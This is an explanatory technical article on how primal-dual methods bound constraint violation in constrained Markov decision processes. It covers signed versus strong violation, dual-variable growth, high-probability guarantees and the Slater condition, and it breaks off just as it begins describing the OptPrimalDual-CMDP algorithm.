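# How primal-dual methods keep constraint violation bounded in constrained reinforcement learning, and what high-probability guarantees require

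## What does it mean for a learning agent to keep constraint violation bounded?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and observing the results. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Its policy assigns a probability to each action in every state. Theorists usually divide the agent's experience into K episodes of H steps each. The agent runs one policy for a whole episode, then uses the data to revise it for the next. A policy's expected return is the total reward in an episode, averaged over the randomness in the environment and in the policy's choice of actions. When the next state depends only on the current state and action, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP).

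Many tasks come with something to keep low as well as something to earn. A self-driving car should arrive quickly without crossing the middle of the road. Szepesvári, in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), gives the example of a government that wants to slow a virus while the economy keeps running. A constrained MDP describes such a task by adding a second number at every step, the cost, and a threshold b for its expected total. Write V_r(π) for the expected reward of policy π over an episode and V_c(π) for its expected cost. The problem is then:

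maximise V_r(π) over all policies π, subject to V_c(π) ≤ b.

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) analyses the learning version of this problem, in which the agent knows neither the transition probabilities nor the average rewards and costs. The agent has to estimate them by running episodes, some of which will break the constraint. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is unavoidable without further assumptions, because nobody can know that an action is unsafe before trying it at least once. The theory therefore concentrates on how much violation accumulates over the K episodes. A satisfactory limit on this total is usually called "bounded violation", but researchers have used the term for guarantees of very different strength.

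### Why the best policy may have to toss a coin

These guarantees differ even in a constrained MDP with one state, two actions and one step per episode (H = 1). The risky action earns reward 1 and incurs a cost of 1 with probability 0.8. The cautious action earns no reward and incurs a cost of 1 with probability 0.2. The threshold is b = 0.5, and the agent plays K = 10,000 episodes.

A policy is a single number p, the probability of taking the risky action. Its expected reward is p and its expected cost is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. The constraint 0.2 + 0.6p ≤ 0.5 holds exactly when p ≤ 0.5, so the best policy takes each action half the time and earns 0.5 per episode on average. An agent that cannot randomise must take the cautious action to stay safe, and earns 0. Always taking the cautious action is a strictly safe policy, meaning its expected cost is strictly below the threshold.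 The difference is called the slack, and equals ξ = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, proved a general version of this for long-run average reward and a single cost constraint. Under a condition on which states the process can reach, some optimal policy either takes one fixed action in each state or uses a biased coin at every step to choose between two such policies. Plotting policies with expected cost on one axis and expected reward on the other shows why the coin can be needed. Policies without randomness appear as separate points, and the cost threshold usually falls between two of them. Mixing those two policies fills in the line between their points, and the best safe policy is where that line meets the threshold.

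This complicates planning. In an ordinary MDP, the agent can work backwards from the last step and take the best action in each state, but Efroni and colleagues note that this may fail once there is a constraint. The right mix of actions can also depend on where episodes begin. In a two-state problem that Szepesvári works through, the best policy stays in the left state with probability (2β − 1)/β, where β > 0.5 is the chance of starting there. That probability is 1/3 for β = 0.6 and 2/3 for β = 0.75. Requiring policies without randomness doesn't make planning easier, because checking whether any such policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

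### The Lagrangian and the primal-dual loop

One can solve a fully known constrained MDP by linear programming. Primal-dual methods take another route, which Müller and colleagues describe as the preferred one in practice because it is cheap to compute and works with many kinds of policy. They replace the constraint by a price λ ≥ 0 on each unit of cost. The price is the dual variable, or Lagrange multiplier, and the combined objective is the Lagrangian:

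L(π, λ) = V_r(π) + λ (b − V_c(π)).

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then sets λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy satisfies the constraint, the bracket is not negative, so the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves only the reward. If the policy violates the constraint, the opponent can drive L to minus infinity by raising λ without limit. Maximising L against this opponent is therefore the same as solving the original problem. For constrained MDPs, the value stays the same if the opponent chooses λ first and the agent then responds, a property known as strong duality.

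In the two-action example the Lagrangian is

L(p, λ) = p + λ(0.5 − 0.2 − 0.6p) = p(1 − 0.6λ) + 0.3λ.

For λ below 1/0.6 = 5/3, the agent's best response is always the risky action, and L equals 1 − 0.3λ. For λ above 5/3, the best response is always the cautious action, and L equals 0.3λ. L is therefore lowest at λ* = 5/3, which is the correct multiplier because L there equals 0.5, the reward of the best safe policy.

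At λ* = 5/3, the two actions are worth the same, because 1 − (5/3)(0.8) and 0 − (5/3)(0.2) both equal −1/3. An agent that knows only λ* therefore has no reason to prefer the equal mixture to always taking the risky action, even though the latter violates the constraint. Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays the three moves at random with equal probability, Alice breaks even whatever she does, but Bob can exploit her unless she plays the same way. A primal-dual method therefore has to find the right policy as well as the right multiplier, adjusting each in response to the other.

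Starting from λ_1 = 0, the loop is:

```
for k = 1, ..., K:
    improve π_k for the objective  reward − λ_k · cost
    run π_k for one episode and estimate its expected cost C_k
    λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η (C_k − b))
```

The step size η, which is 0.01 in the example, controls how fast the Lagrange multiplier changes. An episode of pure risky play, with expected cost 0.8, raises the multiplier by 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. A cautious episode lowers it by the same amount unless it is already at zero, so the multiplier is a running record of past violation. Algorithms differ in how much they change the policy in the second line of the update. Some solve the whole planning problem at the current multiplier, and Efroni and colleagues call these dual algorithms. Others shift the policy only slightly towards the better actions, which avoids the planning step. Most algorithms also cap the multiplier.

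### Signed and strong violation

Theorists score a learning run on reward and on cost. Regret is the reward lost relative to the best policy π* that satisfies the constraint, summed over episodes: Σ (V_r(π*) − V_r(π_k)). For cost there are two sums in use:

- signed violation: Σ (V_c(π_k) − b)
- strong violation: Σ max(0, V_c(π_k) − b)

An episode below the threshold offsets one above it in the signed sum but not in the strong sum. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, call these sums soft and hard violation, respectively, and Müller and colleagues call them weak and strong regret. Many authors also replace a negative signed total with zero. A bound on the strong sum also bounds the signed sum, but the reverse does not hold because of what Efroni and colleagues call error cancellations.

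The example shows how far apart the sums can be. The table scores four ways of playing the 10,000 episodes.

| Behaviour | Regret | Signed violation | Strong violation | Expected number of episodes with a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture in every episode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Risky and cautious in alternate episodes | 0 | 0 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Always risky | −5,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 8,000 |
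| Always cautious | 5,000 | −3,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

The alternating agent has zero regret and zero signed violation, yet half of its policies exceed the threshold by 0.3, so its strong violation doubles when K doubles. Primal-dual methods tend to oscillate in this way because the policy overshoots while the Lagrange multiplier is still adjusting. In simulations on a small random problem, Müller and colleagues found that the standard method kept violating the constraint throughout the run, although its average error shrank.

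A signed bound suits a limit on a total or an average, such as total energy use or long-run average load, where use below the limit on one day makes up for use above it on another. If the cost limit is 0.5 per episode and the signed violation after 10,000 episodes is at most 100, then a policy drawn at random from the 10,000 has expected cost at most 0.5 + 100/10,000 = 0.51. That may be enough for a user who can train in a simulator and deploy a policy drawn this way. But a signed bound is of little use for a drone that learns in the real world, because flying too cautiously later does not undo an earlier crash.

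A strong bound limits how many episodes can exceed the threshold by ε or more. Each such episode adds at least ε to the strong violation, so a total of 100 allows at most 100/ε of them. With ε = 0.1, that is at most 1,000 episodes out of 10,000. Müller and colleagues use this argument to show that the share of such episodes goes to zero whenever strong violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes K.

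Strong violation depends on what counts as the policy, as the first two rows of the table show. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin before each episode and then commits to one action. Its strong violation is 0 if the coin toss is part of the policy, but about 1,500 if the policy is whatever the agent settled on after the toss, even though its behavior in the environment is the same. The measure is therefore only as meaningful as the definition of policy it uses, and a user who dislikes the alternating agent may have reason to dislike the mixture too.

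Efroni and colleagues proved strong bounds for their linear-programming algorithms but only signed bounds for their dual and primal-dual algorithms, and they left open whether strong bounds were possible for those too. Müller and colleagues were the first to prove strong bounds for a primal-dual method. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) improved the regret bound to the optimal order √K, and *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) reduced the strong violation bound to nearly a constant.

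### Growth like √K, a constant, or zero

Bounds also differ in how the total violation grows with the number of episodes, K. The classical rate is √K, often written Õ(√K), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. With all constants set to 1, a √K bound allows a total of 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million. The bound on the total keeps growing, but the bound on the average per episode falls from 0.01 to 0.001. A user can conclude that the constraint holds on average in the long run, and can estimate roughly how many episodes it takes for the average violation to fall below a given level.

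The constants in these bounds are seldom close to 1. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists the bound of Efroni and colleagues as H²√(S³AK), up to logarithmic factors, for S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps. For a modest problem with S = 10, A = 5 and H = 10, the formula gives about 707,000 after 10,000 episodes, but the total cost cannot exceed HK = 100,000 even if the agent incurs the maximum cost at every step. The bound falls below that maximum only when K exceeds H²S³A, which is 500,000 episodes. The algorithm may do far better than this worst-case bound, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

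A constant bound means that the total violation stays below a fixed number however long the agent runs, though that number may depend heavily on S, A, H and the slack. Liu and colleagues define bounded violation this way, using the signed sum. Such a bound would be useful to an operator with a fixed allowance for damage. Violations can still continue indefinitely. For example, the alternating agent's signed violation never exceeds 0.3, but half its episodes are unsafe however long it runs.

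The strictest guarantee is zero violation in every episode: V_c(π_k) ≤ b for all k at once. Signed and strong violation then no longer differ, because there are no violations to offset. A 0 in a table of results is ambiguous unless the table specifies which kind of violation it reports. Zhou and colleagues compare earlier work in two tables, one for signed and one for strong violation, and both contain zeros. A zero in the signed table allows unsafe episodes if safe ones offset them, while a zero in the strong table allows none. Every method that reaches zero in the strong table starts with knowledge of something safe to do. This agrees with Müller and colleagues' remark about exploration, since an agent without such knowledge has to find out what is safe by trying.

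The bound also depends on which policies are included in the sum. Most algorithms for small problems run the same policies that the theorem covers. The algorithm of Zhou and colleagues also has to learn a description of the environment, so it takes extra exploratory actions that are not part of the policy it returns. The returned policies have regret and signed violation of order √K. Counting the exploratory actions too, the best rate they prove is K^(3/4). For K = 10,000, the two rates are 100 and 1,000, ignoring constants. If the agent learns on a physical robot, the larger number is the relevant one, because the robot can also collide with things while exploring.

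### In expectation, or with probability 1 − δ

All of these totals are random because the agent's data depend on chance and its policies depend on its data. A second run of the same algorithm would give a different total. A guarantee in expectation bounds the average total over many runs. Under a high-probability guarantee, the total stays below the bound with probability at least 1 − δ. The user chooses the confidence parameter δ in advance, and in the example it is 0.01.

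The probability refers to whole learning runs. If a hundred laboratories each ran the algorithm for 10,000 episodes, δ = 0.01 would permit about one of them to exceed the bound, and the theorem puts no limit on how badly. It does not mean that one episode in a hundred may be unsafe. For zero violation, Liu and colleagues write the requirement as

P( V_c(π_k) ≤ b for all k = 1, …, K ) ≥ 1 − δ,

with "for all k" inside the probability. A weaker statement, that each single episode is safe with probability 0.99, would be compatible with about 100 unsafe episodes in every run.

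An expected bound can hide the runs a user worries about. Suppose an algorithm has zero strong violation in 99 runs out of 100 and plays the risky action throughout the remaining one, for a violation of 3,000. The average is 30, which looks harmless. Markov's inequality converts an expected bound into a high-probability one, because a non-negative quantity with average m exceeds m/δ with probability at most δ. But the resulting bound can be too loose to use. An expected strong violation of at most 100 becomes a bound of 100/0.01 = 10,000 with probability 0.99, which is uninformative in the example because no agent can exceed 3,000. *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) uses this conversion on a related problem with noisy constraints and notes that the factor 1/δ is tight for it. Direct high-probability proofs avoid the factor. In the theorem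 of Müller and colleagues, the constants grow only with powers of log(1/δ), and this logarithm is about 4.6 when δ = 0.01.

A high-probability bound is easy to convert into a bound on the expectation when the violation has a known maximum. If the strong violation is at most 100 with probability 0.99 and can never exceed 3,000, its expectation is at most 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 3,000 = 129. The high-probability bound is more useful to a user who gets only one run.

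### Expected cost and the cost actually incurred

Every measure so far uses V_c(π_k), the expected cost of a policy, and not the cost the agent actually incurs. A high-probability guarantee does not change this. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explicitly separates the randomness of learning from the randomness within an episode. Under its safety theorem, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning, the *expected* cost stays below the threshold in all episodes at once, but the cost incurred in an individual episode can still exceed it.

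In the example, each episode has a cost of 0 or 1, so half of all episodes exceed the threshold of 0.5 under the best policy, and one in five exceeds it even under the cautious action. The total over many episodes varies less relative to its mean. Over 10,000 episodes, the equal mixture incurs a cost of 5,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and the total passes 5,116 in about one run in a hundred. This agent has zero violation in every sense of the previous subsections, yet it can still exceed a budget of 5,000 by more than a hundred. The discrepancy is of order √K, so it hardly affects a guarantee that already allows violation of order √K, but a constant or zero bound on violation in expected cost does not carry over to the realized cost.

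Average cost is a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. With longer episodes, a policy that incurs no cost in 99% of episodes and a cost of 50 in the other 1% has an expected cost of 0.5, the same as a policy that incurs 0.5 every time. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) addresses this weakness by constraining the probability that an episode's total cost passes a threshold. This chance constraint is closer to what most people mean by safety, but it is considerably harder to work with. The set of permitted policies is in general no longer convex, so a mixture of two permitted policies may not be permitted. A small error in the learned model can also move probability across the threshold, making a safe policy unsafe.

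A careful choice of cost narrows the gap between expected-cost and probabilistic constraints. If the cost counts the steps an agent spends in forbidden states, the probability of entering them is no larger than the expected count, so keeping the expected count below 0.01 also keeps the probability below 0.01. The two conditions are still not equivalent, because an agent that enters the forbidden region in one episode out of a hundred and stays there for 100 steps has a violation probability of only 0.01 but an expected count of 1. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a suitable expected-cost constraint can imply a probabilistic one without being equivalent to it. A user who needs individual episodes to be safe can therefore make some use of the expected-cost theory by choosing a suitable cost and accepting a policy more cautious than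 the probabilistic requirement demands.

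## How does the dual variable grow as violations accumulate?

The primal-dual loop ends each episode by updating the dual variable:

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η (C_k − b)).

Here C_k is the figure that the algorithm uses for the cost of episode k. A maximum is at least as large as either of its two arguments, so λ_{k+1} ≥ λ_k + η (C_k − b). Rearranging gives

C_k − b ≤ (λ_{k+1} − λ_k) / η.

When we add these inequalities over all K episodes, each intermediate λ_k appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Since λ_1 = 0, the result is

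Σ (C_k − b) ≤ λ_{K+1} / η.

The total measured violation is at most the final dual variable λ divided by the step size. This follows from the update rule alone, so it holds in every run, however poor the agent's policies. Bounding λ therefore also bounds the measured violation. Yu and Neely (2016), in *A Low Complexity Algorithm with O(√T) Regret and Finite Constraint Violations*, prove the inequality in a few lines and devote most of their violation analysis to bounding the dual variable.

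### The dual variable as a queue

The ratio λ/η behaves like the length of a queue. In each episode, C_k units of work arrive and a server can clear up to b units. The backlog grows when C_k exceeds b and shrinks when C_k is below b, but it never falls below zero. Wei, Liu and Ying (2021) describe their dual variable this way in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* and call it a virtual queue, a term from communication network theory. Yu and Neely also took their proof method from that theory, tracking the growth of the squared backlog together with the loss from each decision.

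Because λ is truncated at zero, the agent cannot save slack from cautious episodes to offset later violations, just as a server cannot save capacity it leaves unused on a quiet day. In the two-action example, the risky action exceeds the threshold by 0.3 and the cautious action stays 0.3 below it. With η = 0.01, suppose the agent plays cautiously for 5,000 episodes and then takes the risky action for 5,000. Its signed violations sum to 0, but λ stays at 0 during the first half and climbs to 15 during the second, so λ/η is 1,500. Without the truncation, λ would have fallen to −15 and then returned to 0. A negative λ would also have rewarded the agent for incurring cost.

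Truncation can only raise λ above the plain running total, so the bound still holds. λ_{K+1}/η equals the largest total of C_k − b over any stretch of consecutive episodes ending with the last one, or zero if all those totals are negative. Keeping λ small throughout a run therefore limits the measured violation in every stretch of episodes, not only over the whole run. It does not limit strong violation, which the alternating agent accumulates while keeping λ at or below 0.003.

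The bound fails if the update discards some of the violation. *Doubly-Bounded Queue for Constrained Online Learning* (2024) subtracts a small fraction of the queue in every round to keep it short, and imposes a minimum length. Bounds on such a queue do not translate directly into a bound on violation, so the paper connects the two by a separate argument. In the example, suppose λ lost 0.1% of its value per episode. At λ = 5/3 the loss would be about 0.00167, enough to offset a violation of 0.167. λ could then stay near 5/3 indefinitely while the total violation grew by 0.167 per episode. A cap on λ also discards violation, so capped methods need a further argument too.

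### How long the climb takes

In the example, the agent's best response switches from the risky action to the cautious one at λ* = 5/3. Suppose the agent plays the best response in every episode and the update uses the exact expected cost. Starting from zero, λ rises by 0.003 per episode and passes 5/3 after 556 episodes. By then the agent has accumulated 556 × 0.3 ≈ 167 units of violation, which matches λ/η.

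From then on the agent alternates between safe and unsafe episodes, and λ moves between 1.665 and 1.668. After 10,000 episodes the signed violation is still about 167, or 0.017 per episode, and almost all of it comes from the period when λ was too low. The agent has earned 278 more reward than the best safe policy, which is 5/3 for each unit of signed violation. Strong violation has reached about 1,583, most of it from the oscillation after the climb, when every second episode is unsafe.

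In general the climb costs λ*/η units of violation, so a larger step size makes it cheaper. To see what a larger step costs in return, square the update and add up over episodes. This gives

−Σ λ_k (C_k − b) ≤ (η/2) Σ (C_k − b)².

The left side bounds the regret. If the agent plays the best response to λ_k, its reward minus λ_k times its cost is at least as high as that of the best safe policy π*, whose cost is at most b. So if C_k is the agent's expected cost, its reward in that episode falls short of π*'s by at most −λ_k (C_k − b). When costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, the regret is at most ηKH²/2. If C_k is instead an unbiased sample of the expected cost, the same bound holds for the expected regret.

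The table applies both calculations to the example with K = 10,000. The regret column assumes that the update uses the sampled cost of 0 or 1, so (C_k − b)² is always 0.25.

| Step size η | Episodes until λ passes 5/3 | Violation by then | Upper bound on expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | not reached (λ = 0.3 at the end) | 3,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 5,556 | 1,667 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 556 | 167 | 12.5 |
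| 0.1 | 56 | 17 | 125 |
| 1 | 6 | 1.8 | 1,250 |

The regret in the last column can occur in practice. With η = 4 and sampled costs, a single episode moves λ by 2, so the agent takes the risky action only when λ is exactly 0. In the long run it does so in 3/7 of episodes instead of half, and loses about 714 units of reward over 10,000 episodes. The truncation causes this loss by discarding credit each time a risky episode incurs no cost while λ is 0.

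If λ stays below a fixed level, the violation bound is proportional to 1/η and the regret bound to ηK. A step size of order 1/√K makes both bounds grow like √K. For a single constraint, Efroni and colleagues set η = ρ/(H√K), where ρ is an upper bound on the correct multiplier. In the example, ρ = 5/3 gives η ≈ 0.017.

An agent that must learn the values of its actions also needs time between updates to the dual variable. Wei and colleagues point out that if the dual variable changes too often, the agent cannot solve the planning problem for one value before it changes again, and the method may diverge. If it changes too rarely, regret and constraint violation build up between updates. Their algorithm, Triple-Q, updates the dual variable once every K^0.6 episodes. For K = 10,000, that is every 251 episodes, or about 40 updates in all. The analysis that uses this slower schedule gives regret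 of order K^0.8 instead of √K.

The dual variable stops growing only if some policy meets the threshold. If the threshold in the example is lowered to b = 0.1, even the cautious action exceeds it by 0.1. With η = 0.01, λ passes 5/3 after 239 episodes and the agent switches to the cautious action, but λ keeps rising by 0.001 per episode. After 10,000 episodes, λ is about 11.4 and the total violation is 1,143. In general, if every policy exceeds the threshold by at least some fixed amount g and violations are measured exactly, λ grows by at least ηg per episode. Steady growth long after the agent has become as cautious as it can is therefore a sign that the threshold may be unattainable.

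### What the algorithm measures

The summation bounds measured violation. The bound on true violation has an additional term:

Σ (V_c(π_k) − b) ≤ λ_{K+1}/η + Σ (V_c(π_k) − C_k).

The last sum is the total measurement error, and its behaviour depends on what the algorithm uses for C_k.

The simplest estimate of V_c(π_k) is the cost the agent incurred in the episode. It is noisy, but given everything that happened before the episode, its average is V_c(π_k). *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a sampled estimate with the correct average, so the errors are zero in expectation. This holds even when they are multiplied by λ_k, because the algorithm sets λ_k before it draws the sample.

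In a single run the errors only partly cancel. In the example, the cost of one episode has a standard deviation of 0.4 under either action, so the sum of 10,000 errors has a standard deviation of 40. This is noticeable compared with the 167 units from the climb, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √K.

**A cost function revealed after the episode.** Some models assume that the agent learns afterwards what every action would have cost in every state. Yu, Neely and Wei (2017), in *Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints*, study a learner that chooses a point x_k in each round and then sees a cost function c_k, drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Their update does not use c_k(x_k) alone. It adds a linear estimate of how the cost changes between the current point and the next one:

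λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η (c_k(x_k) + ∇c_k(x_k)·(x_{k+1} − x_k) − b)).

The learner picks x_{k+1} before making this update, so it can take into account how its choice will affect the queue. If the update used only c_k(x_k), the next choice would come too late to make a difference. The price of this design is an extra term in the summation. If D is the largest slope of any cost function, then

Σ (c_k(x_k) − b) ≤ λ_{K+1}/η + D Σ ‖x_{k+1} − x_k‖.

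The differences between consecutive rounds need not cancel, as they would (except for the first and last terms) if the cost function were fixed and linear. The cost function changes every round, and the learner chooses x_{k+1} after seeing c_k, so x_{k+1} may have a low value under c_k only because it fits the noise in c_k.

The bound is therefore useful only when the learner moves slowly. In the example, let x_k be the probability of the risky action. Each action costs 0 or 1 in a given episode, so D = 1. If the agent alternates between the two actions, x_k changes by 1 every episode and the extra term is about 10,000, which is more than the largest possible violation. If x_k changes by at most 0.01 per episode, the term is at most 100. Yu and colleagues keep the learner moving slowly by penalizing the squared distance between consecutive points. With their settings, each move is of order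 1/√K as long as λ/η is of order √K, so the extra term is also of order √K.

Qiu, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Upper Confidence Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDP with Adversarial Loss*, extend this argument to constrained MDPs. They represent a policy by how often it visits each combination of state, action and next state, and they apply the cost function from the previous episode to the new policy. The agent does not know the transition probabilities, so it plans with a set of plausible ones. The plan may change abruptly each time this set changes, so Qiu and colleagues revise the set only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, which makes abrupt changes rare. They also need an extra error term for the difference between how often the agent planned to visit each state and how often its policy visits it on average.

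The algorithms of Efroni and colleagues compute C_k from a learned model of the environment, using an optimistic, deliberately low estimate of the cost. Using a model avoids much of the noise of a single trajectory, but the errors in the cost estimate tend to have the same sign and do not cancel, so they have to shrink as the agent collects data. Suppose the agent lowers the estimated cost of the risky action by 1/√n after n trials. This understates the total violation by about 46 units over the first 556 trials and about 200 over 10,000.

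Triple-Q has a similar bias, although it learns action values directly instead of a model. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) considers agents that observe only part of the state. Its update also uses an estimated cost value, so its basic inequality concerns the estimate and not the true cost.

### From long-term constraints to constrained MDPs

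Much of this analysis comes from online convex optimisation, in which a learner chooses a point in each round and then sees the loss function for that round. The standard algorithm takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest permitted point, which can be slow to compute when the permitted set is complicated. Mahdavi, Jin and Yang (2011) avoided this computation in *Trading Regret for Efficiency* by allowing violations in individual rounds and requiring only that the constraints hold in the long run.

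Mahdavi and colleagues first showed that for any fixed penalty weight on violation, some sequence of losses makes either the regret or the violation grow in proportion to K. The two-action example has the same problem, since a fixed λ below 5/3 leads to 3,000 units of violation and a fixed λ above 5/3 loses 5,000 units of reward. They therefore let the weight respond to past violation, and obtained regret of order √K with violation of order K^(3/4). For K = 10,000 these are 100 and 1,000, ignoring constants.

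Jenatton, Huang and Archambeau (2015), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Long-term Constraints*, made the trade-off between regret and violation adjustable. For any β between 0 and 1, their algorithm has regret of order K^max(β, 1−β) and violation of order K^(1−β/2). Setting β = 1/2 gives the earlier rates. Bringing the violation close to √K requires β close to 1, where regret grows almost in proportion to K.

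Yu and Neely removed this trade-off in 2016 for constraints that are fixed and known to the learner. Their algorithm has regret of order √K, and its violation stays below a constant that does not depend on K. In the notation used here, its step size is √K, so it increases with the length of the run. The dual variable may also reach order √K, and the ratio λ/η stays constant.

Such a large step would ordinarily ruin the regret bound, because of the term (η/2) Σ (C_k − b)². Yu and Neely avoid this because their learner can evaluate the known constraint at its next point before moving there. Most of each squared violation then cancels against that of the following round. The remainder depends on how far the learner moved, and a penalty on movement offsets it. If the learner in the two-action example knew the cost function and adjusted its probability of risky play in this way, their formulas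 would bound the violation over 10,000 rounds by about 3.5 and the regret by less than 140.

The cancellation works only if the constraint stays nearly the same from one round to the next. *Simultaneously Achieving Sublinear Regret and Constraint Violations for Online Convex Optimization* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar queue for constraints that change over time. Its violation bound depends on the total change between consecutive constraints, and is constant only when the constraints change smoothly enough. Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that if constraints can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can always keep both regret and violation growing more slowly than K.

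Random constraints drawn from a fixed distribution lie between these cases. Yu, Neely and Wei proved that regret and violation under such constraints are of order √K in expectation and √K log K with high probability. A reinforcement learning agent with noisy costs faces a similar problem, but it must also learn the transition probabilities. Qiu and colleagues proved a high-probability violation bound of order HS√(AK), up to logarithmic factors, where S is the total number of states across all steps.

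## Why does a strictly safe policy limit the dual variable, and when is a cap enough?

About λ*/η units of violation accumulate while the dual variable rises to its correct value λ*, so bounding the violation requires a bound on λ*. That bound comes from an assumption about the environment rather than from the update rule. The assumption, called the Slater condition, is that there is a strictly safe policy π̄, with V_c(π̄) ≤ b − ξ for some slack ξ > 0. The agent does not need to know this policy.

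### How the slack bounds λ*

Let D(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach at multiplier λ. The correct multiplier λ* makes D as small as possible, and by strong duality D(λ*) equals V_r(π*), the reward of the best safe policy. No policy can exceed D(λ*), including the strictly safe one, so

V_r(π*) = D(λ*) ≥ V_r(π̄) + λ* (b − V_c(π̄)) ≥ V_r(π̄) + λ* ξ.

Rearranging gives

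λ* ≤ (V_r(π*) − V_r(π̄)) / ξ ≤ H/ξ,

where the last step holds because rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. In the example, the cautious action gives (0.5 − 0)/0.3 = 5/3, so the first bound is exact. The cruder bound H/ξ gives 10/3, twice the true value. Efroni and colleagues prove a slightly more general version, which also limits multipliers that are only nearly optimal: if D(λ) ≤ M, then λ ≤ (M − V_r(π̄))/ξ.

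The multiplier λ* also measures how much reward the agent gains per unit of extra cost allowed. Raising the threshold in the example from 0.5 to 0.56 lets the agent take the risky action with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5. Its reward rises by 0.1, which is 5/3 times the extra 0.06 in cost. Because agents can mix policies, each equal increase in the threshold adds at most as much reward as the one before. The rate at b therefore cannot exceed the average rate between the cost of π̄ and b, which gives the bound.

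A small slack permits a very large λ*. Suppose the risky action had an expected cost of 0.51 and the cautious one 0.49. The slack would be 0.01 and λ* would be 50. With η = 0.01, each risky episode would raise λ by only 0.0001, so it would take 500,000 such episodes for λ to reach 50.

Strong duality does not require any slack. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) proves it for long-run average reward without the Slater condition, and uses the condition only to bound λ*. Without slack, the optimal multipliers can be unbounded. In the example with b = 0.2, only the cautious action is safe and the slack is zero. D(λ) is then 0 for every λ ≥ 5/3, so all of these multipliers are optimal.

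### A cap needs a different argument

Many algorithms use the bound on λ* to force the dual variable into an interval [0, U]:

λ_{k+1} = min(U, max(0, λ_k + η (C_k − b))).

Efroni and colleagues cap the dual variable λ_k because the agent's action values include λ_k times the expected cost. Without a cap, these values could grow indefinitely. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) also restricts every dual variable to an interval whose upper end is at least H/ξ.

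A capped dual variable stops recording violation once it reaches U, so λ_{K+1}/η no longer bounds the total. Another argument takes its place, which compares the changing λ_k with a fixed λ from the same interval. Clipping a number to an interval never moves it away from a point inside the interval, so

(λ_{k+1} − λ)² ≤ (λ_k − λ + η (C_k − b))².

Expanding the square and adding up over episodes, as in the earlier derivation for λ = 0, gives

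Σ (λ − λ_k)(C_k − b) ≤ λ²/(2η) + (η/2) Σ (C_k − b)².

This is a regret bound for the dual variable. It limits how much larger the agent's total penalty for violations would have been with a fixed λ than with the changing λ_k.

The policies need a regret bound too. Suppose that, on the objective reward − λ_k · cost, they lose at most R_π in total relative to π*. Since π* is safe, its Lagrangian value is at least V_r(π*) whatever λ_k is. Hence

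Σ (V_r(π*) − V_r(π_k)) + Σ λ_k (V_c(π_k) − b) ≤ R_π.

If the update uses exact costs, C_k = V_c(π_k), then adding the two inequalities cancels every term with λ_k. What remains is

Regret + λ · Violation ≤ R for every λ between 0 and U,

where R = R_π + U²/(2η) + ηKH²/2 and the violation is the signed sum. Setting λ = 0 bounds the regret by R. Setting λ = U gives Regret + U · Violation ≤ R.

The last inequality does not yet bound the violation, because an agent that breaks the constraint can earn more than π* and have negative regret. The Lagrangian at λ* limits how negative. No policy exceeds V_r(π*) there, so V_r(π_k) − λ* (V_c(π_k) − b) ≤ V_r(π*) in every episode, and adding up gives

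Regret ≥ −λ* · Violation.

In other words, a unit of violation buys at most λ* units of reward. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) proves a counterpart for long-run average reward, with an additional noise term of order √(T log(1/δ)) after T steps. Substituting the lower bound on regret into the inequality for λ = U gives the result:

Violation ≤ R / (U − λ*).

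If the agent always plays the best response, R_π = 0. Every episode of the example is 0.3 above or below the threshold, so with η = 0.01 and U = 10/3, R is about 560 over 10,000 episodes and the violation bound is 336. The actual violation, from the previous section, is 167.

The argument requires the cap U to be larger than λ*. With a cap of 1.5, λ reaches the cap after 500 episodes and stays there. The risky action remains the best response, and the violation reaches 3,000 after 10,000 episodes. A cap of exactly λ* = 5/3 is not enough, because the two actions have equal value at the cap and an agent that breaks ties in favour of the risky action will play it forever.

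### OptPrimalDual-CMDP step by step

OptPrimalDual-CMDP, one of the algorithms of Efroni and colleagues, is a standard example of a capped method. With one constraint, and with their costs converted to rewards, each episode goes as follows:

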